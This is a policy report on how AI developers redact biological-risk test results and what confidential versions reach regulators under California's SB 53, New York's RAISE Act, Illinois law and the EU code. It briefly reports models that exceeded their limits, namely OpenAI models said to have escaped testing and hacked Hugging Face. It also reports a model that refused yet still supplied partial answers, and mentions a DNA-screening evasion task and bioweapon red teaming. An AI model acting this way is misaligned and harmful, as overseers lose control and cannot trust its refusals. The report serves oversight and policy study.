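# Redacted public reports on AI biological risk and the confidential versions given to governments

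## Why developers publish only part of their biological test results

Companies that build the most capable AI models test whether those models could help someone make or use a biological weapon. They publish some of the results, usually in the model report (also called a system card or model card) that gives a new model's safety test results on release. They keep the rest internal or share it with a government or with reviewers they have chosen. Many of these companies also publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a framework. Nine of them set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. Biological tests supply much of the evidence on whether a model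 has reached a threshold.

Anthropic's model report for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, gives the model's scores on three biological tests without the questions, the model's answers or the steps at which it went wrong. The model scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, on which human experts average 0.221. On two longer tasks, in which a model has to design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, it scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 on these tasks notable. The report refers readers to earlier model reports for descriptions of the tests.

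Outsiders need the unpublished material even to interpret the published scores. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's old version of the VCT (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the recently updated version (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. That is probably right, but outsiders can't see the questions or answers, so they have to take it on trust.

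### The 2023 red-teaming account

Anthropic chose early on to publish only part of its results. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) described a six-month project in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours red teaming a Claude model (testing it by attacking it). They tried to get harmful information from it, including help with designing and acquiring biological weapons, through a secure interface without the monitoring that applied to ordinary users.

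Anthropic published its conclusion that the model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, rarely in most of the areas studied but frequently in others. It also reported that larger models seemed more capable. The help a bad actor could get was likely small at the time but growing fast, and Anthropic worried that the risk could become real within two to three years. Changing the training and filtering the model's output reduced the risk.

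Anthropic called the details "highly sensitive" and left them out of its post. The post didn't name the areas in which the model did well or give any scores, although the project had produced quantitative tests. Governments and other AI labs got briefings on the details. The public could learn that Anthropic was worried but couldn't judge whether the worry was justified.

Anthropic wasn't alone in this work, and the main kinds of biological evaluation were already in use by December 2023. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told a US Senate forum that month that his firm had been red teaming models for their developers since February and was also building tests and running controlled experiments.

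### What each kind of test could give away

The simplest kind of biological test is the knowledge benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, looked at eight AI companies and found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is much harder to interpret because real laboratory work involves a lot that no question tests.

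Some benchmarks would help an attacker more than others if their questions leaked. The VCT's 322 questions cover methods with both good and bad uses but exclude overtly hazardous material, according to SecureBio, the biosecurity organization that developed the test. SecureBio also has a test about work on specific human pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse, and an answer key to that test would presumably be more useful to an attacker.

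Critics may need to see how a test's questions work to evaluate it. ProtocolQA, a public benchmark, inserts errors into published laboratory protocols and asks the model to find them. Ho and Berg objected that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it's unclear what the test measures. They could make that objection only because the benchmark's designers had explained how they built it.

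In an agentic task, a model carries out a job in many steps, using software tools. In one SecureBio task, the model designs fragments of viral DNA that get past DNA manufacturers' screening and can still be assembled into the target gene. A transcript of a successful run is close to a set of instructions, which is a strong reason to keep it private. Unfortunately, it is also the evidence a critic most needs. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model often said it couldn't help and then gave part of the answer. On one protein design task it issued a refusal in every run and still earned points, so anyone who saw only the refusal rate would have thought the model safer than it was.

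Anthropic ran a version of the screening task on Mythos 5.1, which met all five grading criteria for one pathogen out of ten. The accompanying text doesn't name the pathogen. Anthropic concedes that the automatic grading can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would never yield a functional virus. Someone would have to look at the designs to find out how often either happens.

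In expert red teaming, specialists work with a model on a dangerous scenario and then rate how much it helped. Anthropic publishes its rating scale, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2. The experts judged the resulting scenarios largely feasible, which is an obvious reason not to publish them.

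A critic mostly wants to know who the experts were. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model can't yet replace the scarce specialists needed to develop novel weapons. But it points out that this conclusion relies heavily on the judgment of a group that may have had fewer than ten people. Only three experts rated the chemical scenarios, and one of them gave the model a 0 while the other two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. With panels this small, replacing one expert could change the result. SecureBio disclosed details about its experts that seem unlikely to help an attacker. It listed their fields and reported that three PhDs with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours on GPT-5.5.

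Uplift trials compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. Anthropic doesn't run them for every model, but its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview lists two, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. The full results could be the most dangerous biological test results to publish, because they would show where untrained people get stuck and which of those obstacles a model removes.

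Omitted scoring details also leave the most room for readers to be misled. In its 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that participants with only the internet scored 25%, and it set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that baseline. Ho and Berg calculated that the threshold would be 125%, which is possible only if scores can exceed 100%. They couldn't tell whether scores could, because Anthropic had published neither the scoring rubric nor the range of possible scores. Anthropic could surely have published the range safely, though the rubric might well be hazardous.

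### How a detail goes missing

Details can be left out of the public version of a report in several ways. The most visible is a marked redaction, which shows that something was removed and sometimes explains why. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, a periodic assessment of the catastrophic risks from all the company's models and safeguards together, has "Redacted" in its file name and a section on the scope of the redactions. SecureBio made a smaller marked redaction when it quoted one of GPT-5.5's refusals and replaced the goal the model had named with "[dual-use objective]". The law also allows for marked redaction, as California's SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish for reasons that include protecting public safety and national security.

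Some omissions are unmarked, such as the score range in the Opus 4 trial, so readers have no sign that anything is missing. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), states that model reports often omit basic details of method, and that developers sometimes modify a published benchmark without clearly explaining the changes.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer left something out of a report or never had it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's November model report that the model hadn't reached the company's higher biological threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have counted as reaching it. The public text would look the same whether Anthropic keeps a numerical cutoff private or, as Mowshowitz suspects, has no cutoff and decides by overall judgment.

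Reporting only an average hides information less obviously. Anthropic's reported score of 0.58 on the VCT, for example, summarizes many answers. A model could get that score by being mediocre on every topic, or by failing the harmless topics and doing very well on the worrying ones, and readers couldn't tell which from the average.

Finally, a developer can tell a government something and leave it out of the public version altogether, as Anthropic did with its briefings in 2023. The government may get the same document without redactions, or a separate confidential filing, such as a summary for officials, which could contain more than the public version on some points and less on others. The public hears about it only if someone chooses to mention it.

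Unlike an omission or an averaged result, a marked redaction tells readers that a particular detail is gone. They can see where it was, ask why the developer removed it, and ask anyone who has read the unredacted version whether the removal was fair. A developer that wants to avoid these questions therefore has an incentive to leave a detail out quietly rather than black it out, so a heavily redacted report may be more candid than one with no redactions. Marked redactions also don't show that the remaining text is complete, since the developer may have left out other details without marking them.

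### Reasons for withholding, and who should hear more

Developers most often cite information hazard, the risk that true information will help someone do harm if it spreads. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a proposal from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, sorts details by how widely to share them. It adds attention hazard, the risk of alerting people to a kind of misuse they hadn't considered. These hazards are the best argument for telling a government more than the public. A government can act on a dangerous finding, such as by tightening the rules on DNA orders, and has practice keeping secrets of this kind.

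Test contamination is a separate reason to withhold benchmark questions. If the questions get onto the web, later models may train on them, and their scores will then partly measure memory. This justifies keeping the questions from the public, but any reviewer who will keep them offline can see them, whether or not that reviewer works for a government. Developers already share the VCT with each other on a similar basis. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks VCT scores, quotes an Anthropic model report that describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum".

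Developers withhold some information because it is a trade secret, such as a custom benchmark that was expensive to build or the data behind a model's skill in biology. They want to keep it from competitors, so sharing it with a regulator that keeps its files secure would do the company little harm. Whether the regulator should have the information depends on whether it needs it to judge the risk.

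Contracts may also limit what developers publish, because much of this testing involves outside partners. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop Anthropic's long virology tasks, and Anthropic worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on two others. A partner's terms could forbid publication and might or might not allow disclosure to officials. Even a contract that allows disclosure would not in itself give a developer a reason to share results with a government.

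Secrecy law may also restrict who can read the results if government specialists take part in a test or contribute classified information to it. In that case the government is the natural recipient, and may have known the results before the developer did. An independent scientist without a clearance cannot see them, however trustworthy, whereas the other reasons for withholding results don't rule out sharing them with a scientist the developer trusts.

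These reasons are all legitimate, but none explains why a reader can't learn the maximum score on a test. Ho and Berg think hazard is unlikely to be the only reason for withholding results. They note that companies have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find, since a worrying result brings extra safety work. McCaslin and colleagues add that developers write these reports in a hurry, on commercial schedules. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a result is missing because it was hazardous or because the release was rushed.

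Publishing only part of the results raises the questions of how much of a developer's conclusion a researcher can check from the public text alone, and whether developers who face the same hazards withhold the same details. If one company publishes details that another considers too dangerous to publish, at least one of them has probably misjudged the danger or had some other reason for its decision.

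## California's SB 53: what may be redacted and what the state receives

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a frontier AI framework and a report on each new frontier model, and it sets conditions on redactions. It also creates a confidential channel to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES), but this channel carries different information from the public documents. The act does not require developers to file the unredacted version of anything they publish.

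### Who has to publish, and what

The act applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (section 22757.11(h) and (i)). Fine-tuning and other later training count toward the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (22757.11(j)). Almost all the provisions that matter for biological tests apply only to large developers.

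A large developer must publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects (22757.12(a)). These include how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside testers, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (22757.11(c)). One way this could happen is through expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, such as in a textbook.

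When a developer releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one, it must publish a "transparency report" (22757.12(c)). An ordinary model report can serve as one. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under their framework. A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore release a model above the computing threshold without publishing anything about biological tests.

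The act doesn't specify which tests a large developer has to run, so a developer may have no uplift trial to summarize.

### The redaction clause

Section 22757.12(f)(1) lets a developer make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. Section 22757.12(f)(2) requires the developer to describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the concerns behind the redaction allow, and to keep the unredacted information for five years.

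Most of the usual reasons for withholding biological details fit SB 53's grounds for redaction. Information hazards fall under public safety, and classified material falls under national security or compliance with other laws. Embarrassment and lack of time are not permitted grounds. Test contamination isn't listed either, but a developer could argue that leaked questions would ruin a test on which public safety depends, or that its benchmark is a trade secret. Those are decent arguments for hiding the questions but poor ones for hiding how the developer scored the answers.

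The act's requirement that redactions be "necessary" is strict. If removing a pathogen's name makes a paragraph safe to publish, removing the whole paragraph isn't necessary. It would also be hard to justify redacting the maximum possible score on an uplift trial, a detail missing from Anthropic's 2025 account of its Claude Opus 4 trial. But the act doesn't define "necessary", and nobody reviews redactions before publication, so in practice developers decide for themselves whether their redactions meet the requirement.

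Developers have a weaker duty to explain a redaction when the explanation would itself be hazardous. An attacker who read "we removed the name of the pathogen whose DNA the model got past screening" would learn that such a pathogen exists. Most redactions could still carry a short label, such as "laboratory protocol, removed for public safety", without helping an attacker, so unexplained redactions should be rare if developers follow the law.

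ZwillGen, a law firm, warns companies against redacting trade secrets so heavily that their disclosures stop being useful. The September 2025 analysis of the bill, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), quotes a joint letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that it would be better not to require sensitive information than to make developers justify removing it. The Legislature kept the duty to justify redactions, but by then the bill required far less detail, so the associations got much of what they wanted.

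### How the bill changed in 2025

In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, announced amendments that would make it a first-in-the-nation transparency requirement for the largest AI companies, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. *SB 53* (2025), an earlier analysis by the same Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 16 hearing, describes that version and the amendments Wiener had agreed to make. The table compares both with the law as enacted.

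| Subject | July 2025, with agreed amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | "Specific detail", including how far outsiders can reproduce the developer's assessments | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects |
| Risk assessments of released models | Results in the transparency report | Summaries in the transparency report |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to OES |
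| A model's first crossing of a threshold | Report to the Attorney General | No separate report |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the relevant risks |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

In its September analysis, the committee attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns". Winshell (2025) likewise reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. In their letter, the trade associations thanked lawmakers for reducing the detail required in frameworks and for the change to summaries. The word "summaries" was therefore probably a deliberate choice.

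For biology, the worst loss may be a reporting requirement in the July amendments. A developer would have had to tell the Attorney General when a model first reached one of the developer's biological thresholds, because the bill counted this as a critical safety incident. In the enacted law, an incident generally has to involve actual harm, except in some cases where a model deceives its developer (22757.11(d)). The state may now learn from the developer's website that a model has crossed a biological threshold.

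The July version would also have helped outside researchers directly by requiring developers to disclose how much access they gave outside testers before release and whether they restricted what testers could tell the public or government officials. The enacted law requires only a summary of the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The redaction clause hardly changed from the July bill, which had the same grounds for redaction, the same duty to explain and the same five-year retention period. The clause made sense in that bill because the detailed procedures and full results it required would have contained plenty of hazardous material to redact. The final law requires summaries, which need much less redaction.

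### Leaving a detail out without redacting it

If a large developer ran an uplift trial and found that its model helps novices past a particular laboratory step, it could publish a full account of the trial with only that step blacked out. It would have to say what kind of information it had removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The developer could instead write that people with the model did somewhat better than people without it, and that the result fell short of the threshold. This would summarize the assessment and its result, as section 22757.12(c)(2) requires. The developer wouldn't have removed the laboratory step, because it was never in the document.

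The duty to explain probably doesn't apply to this second version. It applies when a developer "redacts information in a document", and redacting normally means removing something from a text that contained it. The duty to keep the original depends on the same condition, so the redaction clause wouldn't require the developer to retain the details of the trial either.

The opposing argument relies on section 5(b), which requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, chiefly transparency. If a developer wrote a full internal report and published the same report minus six paragraphs, a court might reasonably call that a redaction even if nothing was blacked out. The argument is much weaker if the developer wrote its public summary from scratch. The drafting history also counts against it, since lawmakers switched from results to summaries knowing that companies wanted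 to publish less.

Other parts of the act limit how much a summary can leave out. A single sentence saying that the model passed its biological tests might not be a "compliant document" under section 22757.15(a), because it barely summarizes the assessments. Section 22757.12(e) also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an omission can make a true statement misleading. A developer might break this rule by citing a mediocre average score as reassurance while knowing that the model scored very high on the dangerous questions, so it would be legally safer to publish no score.

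A developer could voluntarily promise in its framework to mark and explain every significant omission from its biological results. The act makes frameworks binding, so breaking that promise could lead to a penalty. But the developer would take on legal risk that its competitors avoid, and it could later withdraw the promise as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days (22757.12(b)(2)).

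Because the act requires a justification only for redactions, it adds to the incentive to omit details without saying so. It encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice but expressly doesn't require them (22757.12(c)(4)).

### What the state receives

Large developers must send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models (22757.12(d)). The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to OES in writing. According to the committee's September analysis, the most serious risks may appear well before release, but transparency reports cover only released models.

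These confidential summaries may have little to do with what a developer redacted from its public reports. A developer could redact ten pages of biological results from a model report and then send OES a summary that doesn't mention them, because the summary covers internal use and the results are about what outside users could do with the released model. Biological risks from internal use count in principle, since an employee might misuse a model that lacks the public version's safeguards. But the only internal risk the act singles out is a model getting around its developer's oversight, so the summaries will probably cover loss of control more than biology.

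The redaction clause applies only to published documents, so it doesn't cover filings with the state. A developer doesn't need permission to redact a summary it writes itself. But the ban on misleading statements seems to cover these filings, because it isn't limited to public statements.

SB 53 gives OES no express power to request the assessment behind a summary or the redacted text. The Attorney General could presumably obtain the text in an investigation or a lawsuit, which would explain why developers have to keep it for five years. SB 53 has no equivalent of the right of access in SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and stricter bill. According to the digest on LegiPlex, a legislation tracker, SB 1047 would have required a developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol for as long as the model was available plus five years, and to give the Attorney General access to it. Newsom vetoed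 that bill in 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored how people would use them.

There is a reasonable case for leaving it out, because a state office that held every developer's unredacted biological results would be an attractive target for spies and criminals. The trade associations were already worried about how well OES would protect the summaries. But the law could have given the state a right to inspect the originals at the company's offices without storing copies.

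The summaries may also fail to reach the people who could use them. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a page that tracks the bill's versions, shows that lawmakers moved incident reporting from the Attorney General to OES and added the confidential summaries in the same round of amendments, so the office that receives the summaries doesn't enforce the act. OES has to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know (22757.13(b)(2)). Another clause lets OES and the Attorney General share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies (22757.13(e)), but it doesn't mention the summaries. If a summary revealed a weakness in the screening of DNA orders, it's unclear whether OES could forward it to federal biosecurity officials. The developer could brief those officials itself, as Anthropic did with governments in 2023.

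The public can't get the summaries through a records request, because section 22757.13(f) exempts them from the California Public Records Act. The Legislature's stated reason is that the summaries may contain information that could threaten public safety. That is a good reason to withhold the dangerous passages, but the exemption covers the harmless ones too. Starting in January 2027, OES must report annually to the Legislature and the Governor on safety incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Neither has to report on the summaries, not even the number received.

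### Who can challenge a redaction

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties (22757.15(b)). The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that the law counts as large, the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also follow the redaction rules, but the penalty section doesn't apply to them.

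The penalty section doesn't list unjustified redaction as a violation. The Attorney General would have to argue that a document with unnecessary or unexplained redactions isn't "compliant". That argument seems right, since otherwise a developer could ignore the redaction clause without consequences, but a company could contest it.

A developer couldn't defend an unnecessary redaction by showing it acted in good faith. The good-faith defense in section 22757.12(e)(2) applies only to the ban on misleading statements, and it requires that the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances. It might protect a developer that gave a mistaken explanation for a redaction because it honestly and reasonably overestimated a danger, but the redaction would still have to be necessary.

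An outside researcher who suspects that a developer has redacted too much has no right under the act to see the redacted text or to sue. The researcher can complain to the Attorney General, but must do so without knowing what the developer removed.

SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who reports a violation to the Attorney General, to a federal authority or to certain people inside the company (Labor Code section 1107.1). The term means an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it probably includes the staff who run biological evaluations. The act doesn't protect covered employees who go to a journalist or an independent scientist. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

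The September amendments removed contractors' whistleblower protections, and the committee pointed out that this leaves out red-teamers and auditors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also criticized the late narrowing of eligibility. The July bill would have banned contracts that stop outside safety testers from taking serious concerns to the Attorney General. Excluding contractors matters more for biology than for most subjects. Developers rely heavily on outside specialists in biology, so the people best able to tell that a redaction was unnecessary will often be contractors.

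### Confidentiality contracts

One objection to the redaction clause is that it could force a developer to break either a contract or the law. A developer may have promised an outside tester or research partner that it would keep certain results confidential, but a private contract isn't a ground for redaction, and the trade secret ground covers only the developer's own secrets.

A developer should rarely have to reveal a partner's confidential material, because the act requires summaries, and a developer can usually summarize a result without including that material. Publishing a partner's trade secret might violate trade secret law, in which case the developer can redact it to comply with that law.

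Under section 5(d), the act doesn't apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. A developer that tests its models with federal specialists can therefore keep its contractual promises to them. If the contract forbids the developer even to mention a finding, the duty to explain presumably doesn't apply either, and the public version may show no sign that the finding exists.

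The act should prevail over private contracts that forbid even a summary, because a company generally can't escape a legal duty by promising someone else that it won't perform it. Developers have known since September 2025 what they need to disclose and can write an exception into any new contract, so a developer that signs one without an exception is responsible for the resulting conflict.

### The law in 2026

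The law's first big public test was a hacking incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported in August that OpenAI's models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law didn't cover the incident and that Wiener considered this a mistake. The law probably wouldn't cover a biological near miss either. If a model gave someone real help with a pathogen and the developer cut off access in time, there would be no resulting harm to report.

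*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how much detail a framework needs among the still undecided questions that California has to settle early in implementing the law. The state could therefore press for fuller accounts of biological thresholds without amending the statute. It would have to rely mostly on persuasion, or on indicating what the Attorney General considers compliant, because the act gives no agency express power to write rules on detail or redaction. One of the study's writers now works at OES, so the office is presumably familiar with the issue.

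Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. That description overstates the government's ability to verify redacted biological results. The state has the same public version as everyone else unless the Attorney General starts an investigation, and it would have to suspect a problem before seeing the redacted evidence.

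Independent audits could help with this, and California passed laws on the subject in September 2026. How much an audit helps with redactions depends on whether the auditor can read the unredacted version and say publicly whether the redactions were necessary. Under the audit provisions that lawmakers dropped from SB 53, auditors would have received all the information they needed to judge whether a developer was following its own safety protocol. But they wouldn't have had to judge its redactions, and the public would have seen only a high-level summary in the Attorney General's annual report.

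## New York, Illinois and the European Union: what governments receive beyond the public text

SB 53 gives nobody outside the company a right to read what the company redacted. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that gave officials this right, then removed the right nine months later. Illinois gives it to a private auditor. The European Union's code of practice goes furthest, since developers that sign it agree to send a regulator the full results and publish only a summary.

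Suppose that under a developer's framework, a model reaches the biological threshold when it can guide a novice through certain laboratory tasks, and the developer blacks out the list of tasks in the public version. A reader can't tell whether the threshold is strict or far too lenient, so it matters who else can see the list.

### New York: the right of access that disappeared

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, required large developers to write a "safety and security protocol", roughly what SB 53 calls a framework. The protocol had to describe in detail how the developer tested for dangerous capabilities. The developer had to publish it with "appropriate redactions" and send the same redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. If those officials asked, the developer also had to show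 them the protocol "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law".

Under that bill, a developer could have cited public safety or trade secrets to hide the list of laboratory tasks from the public, but not from the state. The bill required developers to "transmit" the redacted copy but only to "grant" officials access to the fuller one, so officials could presumably have read the fuller copy at the company's offices without keeping a copy.

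The public would have received less than it does under SB 53. Developers would not have had to explain their redactions or publish any test results. They could have redacted information to protect public safety (as far as they could reasonably predict the risks), trade secrets, and the privacy of employees and customers, or because state or federal law restricts it.

Officials had a right to see a developer's protocol but not its test results. The bill required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure, and to keep those records until five years after the model's deployment ended. But developers didn't have to show the records to anyone, so an official could have learned how a company planned to run an uplift trial without learning what it found. The records would still have existed if the Attorney General later sued.

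Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

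That complaint is fair for some of the original text, such as its ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk", but it is a poor reason to drop the right of access, which specified who could ask, what they could see and which redactions could remain. The right was probably lost because lawmakers replaced the whole text with one modeled on California's SB 53, which had no such right. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as closely tracking SB 53 in many respects.

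### What New York officials will get instead

New York's amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). Its publishing duties and its redaction clause, section 1421(5), closely follow those in SB 53. In the example, the public would learn that the developer had removed something and probably why, but officials would learn no more than the public.

The amendments also dropped the duty to keep records detailed enough for tests to be repeated. A developer now has to keep only what it redacts from a published document, as under SB 53.

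The original bill also banned developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in or about the documents it required. The amended act covers only statements, with the same good-faith exception as SB 53. It no longer requires proof that the developer knew a statement was misleading, which makes violations easier for the Attorney General to prove. But the original wording covered unmarked omissions directly, and now the Attorney General would have to show that an omission made a published statement misleading. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

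Officials will also hear about fewer near misses. Under the original version, developers had to report unauthorized use of a model, or a critical failure of its safeguards, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That could have covered a user who got past the safeguards and received real help with a pathogen, even if the company stopped the user in time. The amended definition, like California's, generally requires actual harm.

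New York improved on SB 53 in a few places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A developer that writes vaguely about its biological thresholds, even if it redacts nothing, therefore has a weaker claim to compliance in New York. Large developers must send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies, which SB 53 doesn't clearly allow.

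The office might be able to restore some of the lost access. Section 1429 lets it adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements, and gives "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office" as one example. Developers already have to publish their frameworks, so sending the office the public version would achieve almost nothing. The example makes much more sense if the office can ask for the unredacted version. The redaction clause wouldn't prevent this, because it applies to documents that developers publish.

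A developer would reply that lawmakers considered an explicit right of access and deleted it, so an agency shouldn't restore it by rule. That's a serious argument, but it is weaker when the statute introduces its examples with "including but not limited to".

 The outcome may depend on whether the office is willing to test its powers in court.

New York is already preparing for January. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the state had opened registration for large developers and that Attorney General Letitia James had announced a dedicated enforcement unit. Registration gives the state a company's owners, addresses and contacts, but no information about its tests.

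*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential AI safety reports. This would help officials in other states, but it wouldn't add biological detail to the reports.

### Illinois: the auditor sees the unredacted version

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on July 6, 2026. It was the first in the country to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* otherwise follows SB 53 closely, and section 10(g) repeats SB 53's redaction clause. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes redactions as being at the developer's discretion, which is true of the initial decision.

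The audit lets someone outside the company question that decision. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including "all unredacted versions of materials published pursuant to this Act". In the example, the auditor would see the list of laboratory tasks.

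The auditor also has to check compliance with all of section 10, including the redaction clause. An unnecessary or unexplained redaction breaks that clause, so the auditor should report it if it is a material deviation. The audit provisions that California dropped from SB 53 didn't cover redactions.

Unmarked omissions are harder for an auditor to catch because the unredacted version leaves out the same details. The auditor could still ask for the records of an uplift trial, arguing that nobody can tell whether a summary is fair without seeing the results. Section 10's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk strengthens the case for asking.

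The act requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but it doesn't require any knowledge of biology. Even an excellent machine learning engineer might not know whether a blacked-out laboratory step is dangerous or standard textbook material. An auditor without a biologist would probably accept the developer's explanation. Developers may also ban note taking and copying, and may require auditors to read the material on the developer's premises. These precautions are sensible for hazardous documents, but they make a long set of test transcripts difficult to check.

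The developer may then redact the audit report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If the auditor wrote that the developer had hidden a harmless list of tasks, the developer could redact the list again, and perhaps some of the criticism too. It would have to justify doing so, and a redaction that served only to hide criticism would be illegal, but an official reading the redacted copy might not be able to recognize one.

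It's unclear whether officials can ever demand the unredacted audit report. Section 10(d)(4)(B) gives them access to the report on request, but "with redactions", which seems to add little to the copy they already have. But section 15(f) exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected the state to hold some. The state could get one without a routine right of access if a developer handed it over voluntarily or the Attorney General obtained it in a lawsuit.

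The act also does not give auditors a protected way to go to the state themselves. Its whistleblower section covers certain employees of the developer, and developers may impose confidentiality requirements on auditors. An auditor who thinks the developer redacted the report unfairly might have to stay quiet.

Illinois officials also receive summaries of risks from developers' internal use of their models, but the Illinois law, like SB 53, does not expressly permit officials to share them with the federal government.

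### The European Union: a full report for the regulator

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls this presumption a strong incentive to sign.

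The EU code's Safety and Security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, signatories must always address four categories of risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Signatories write a framework and, for each model, a confidential "Model Report", which is separate from the model report that companies publish at release. They send the Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time the model reaches the EU market. They may redact it only where national security law requires.

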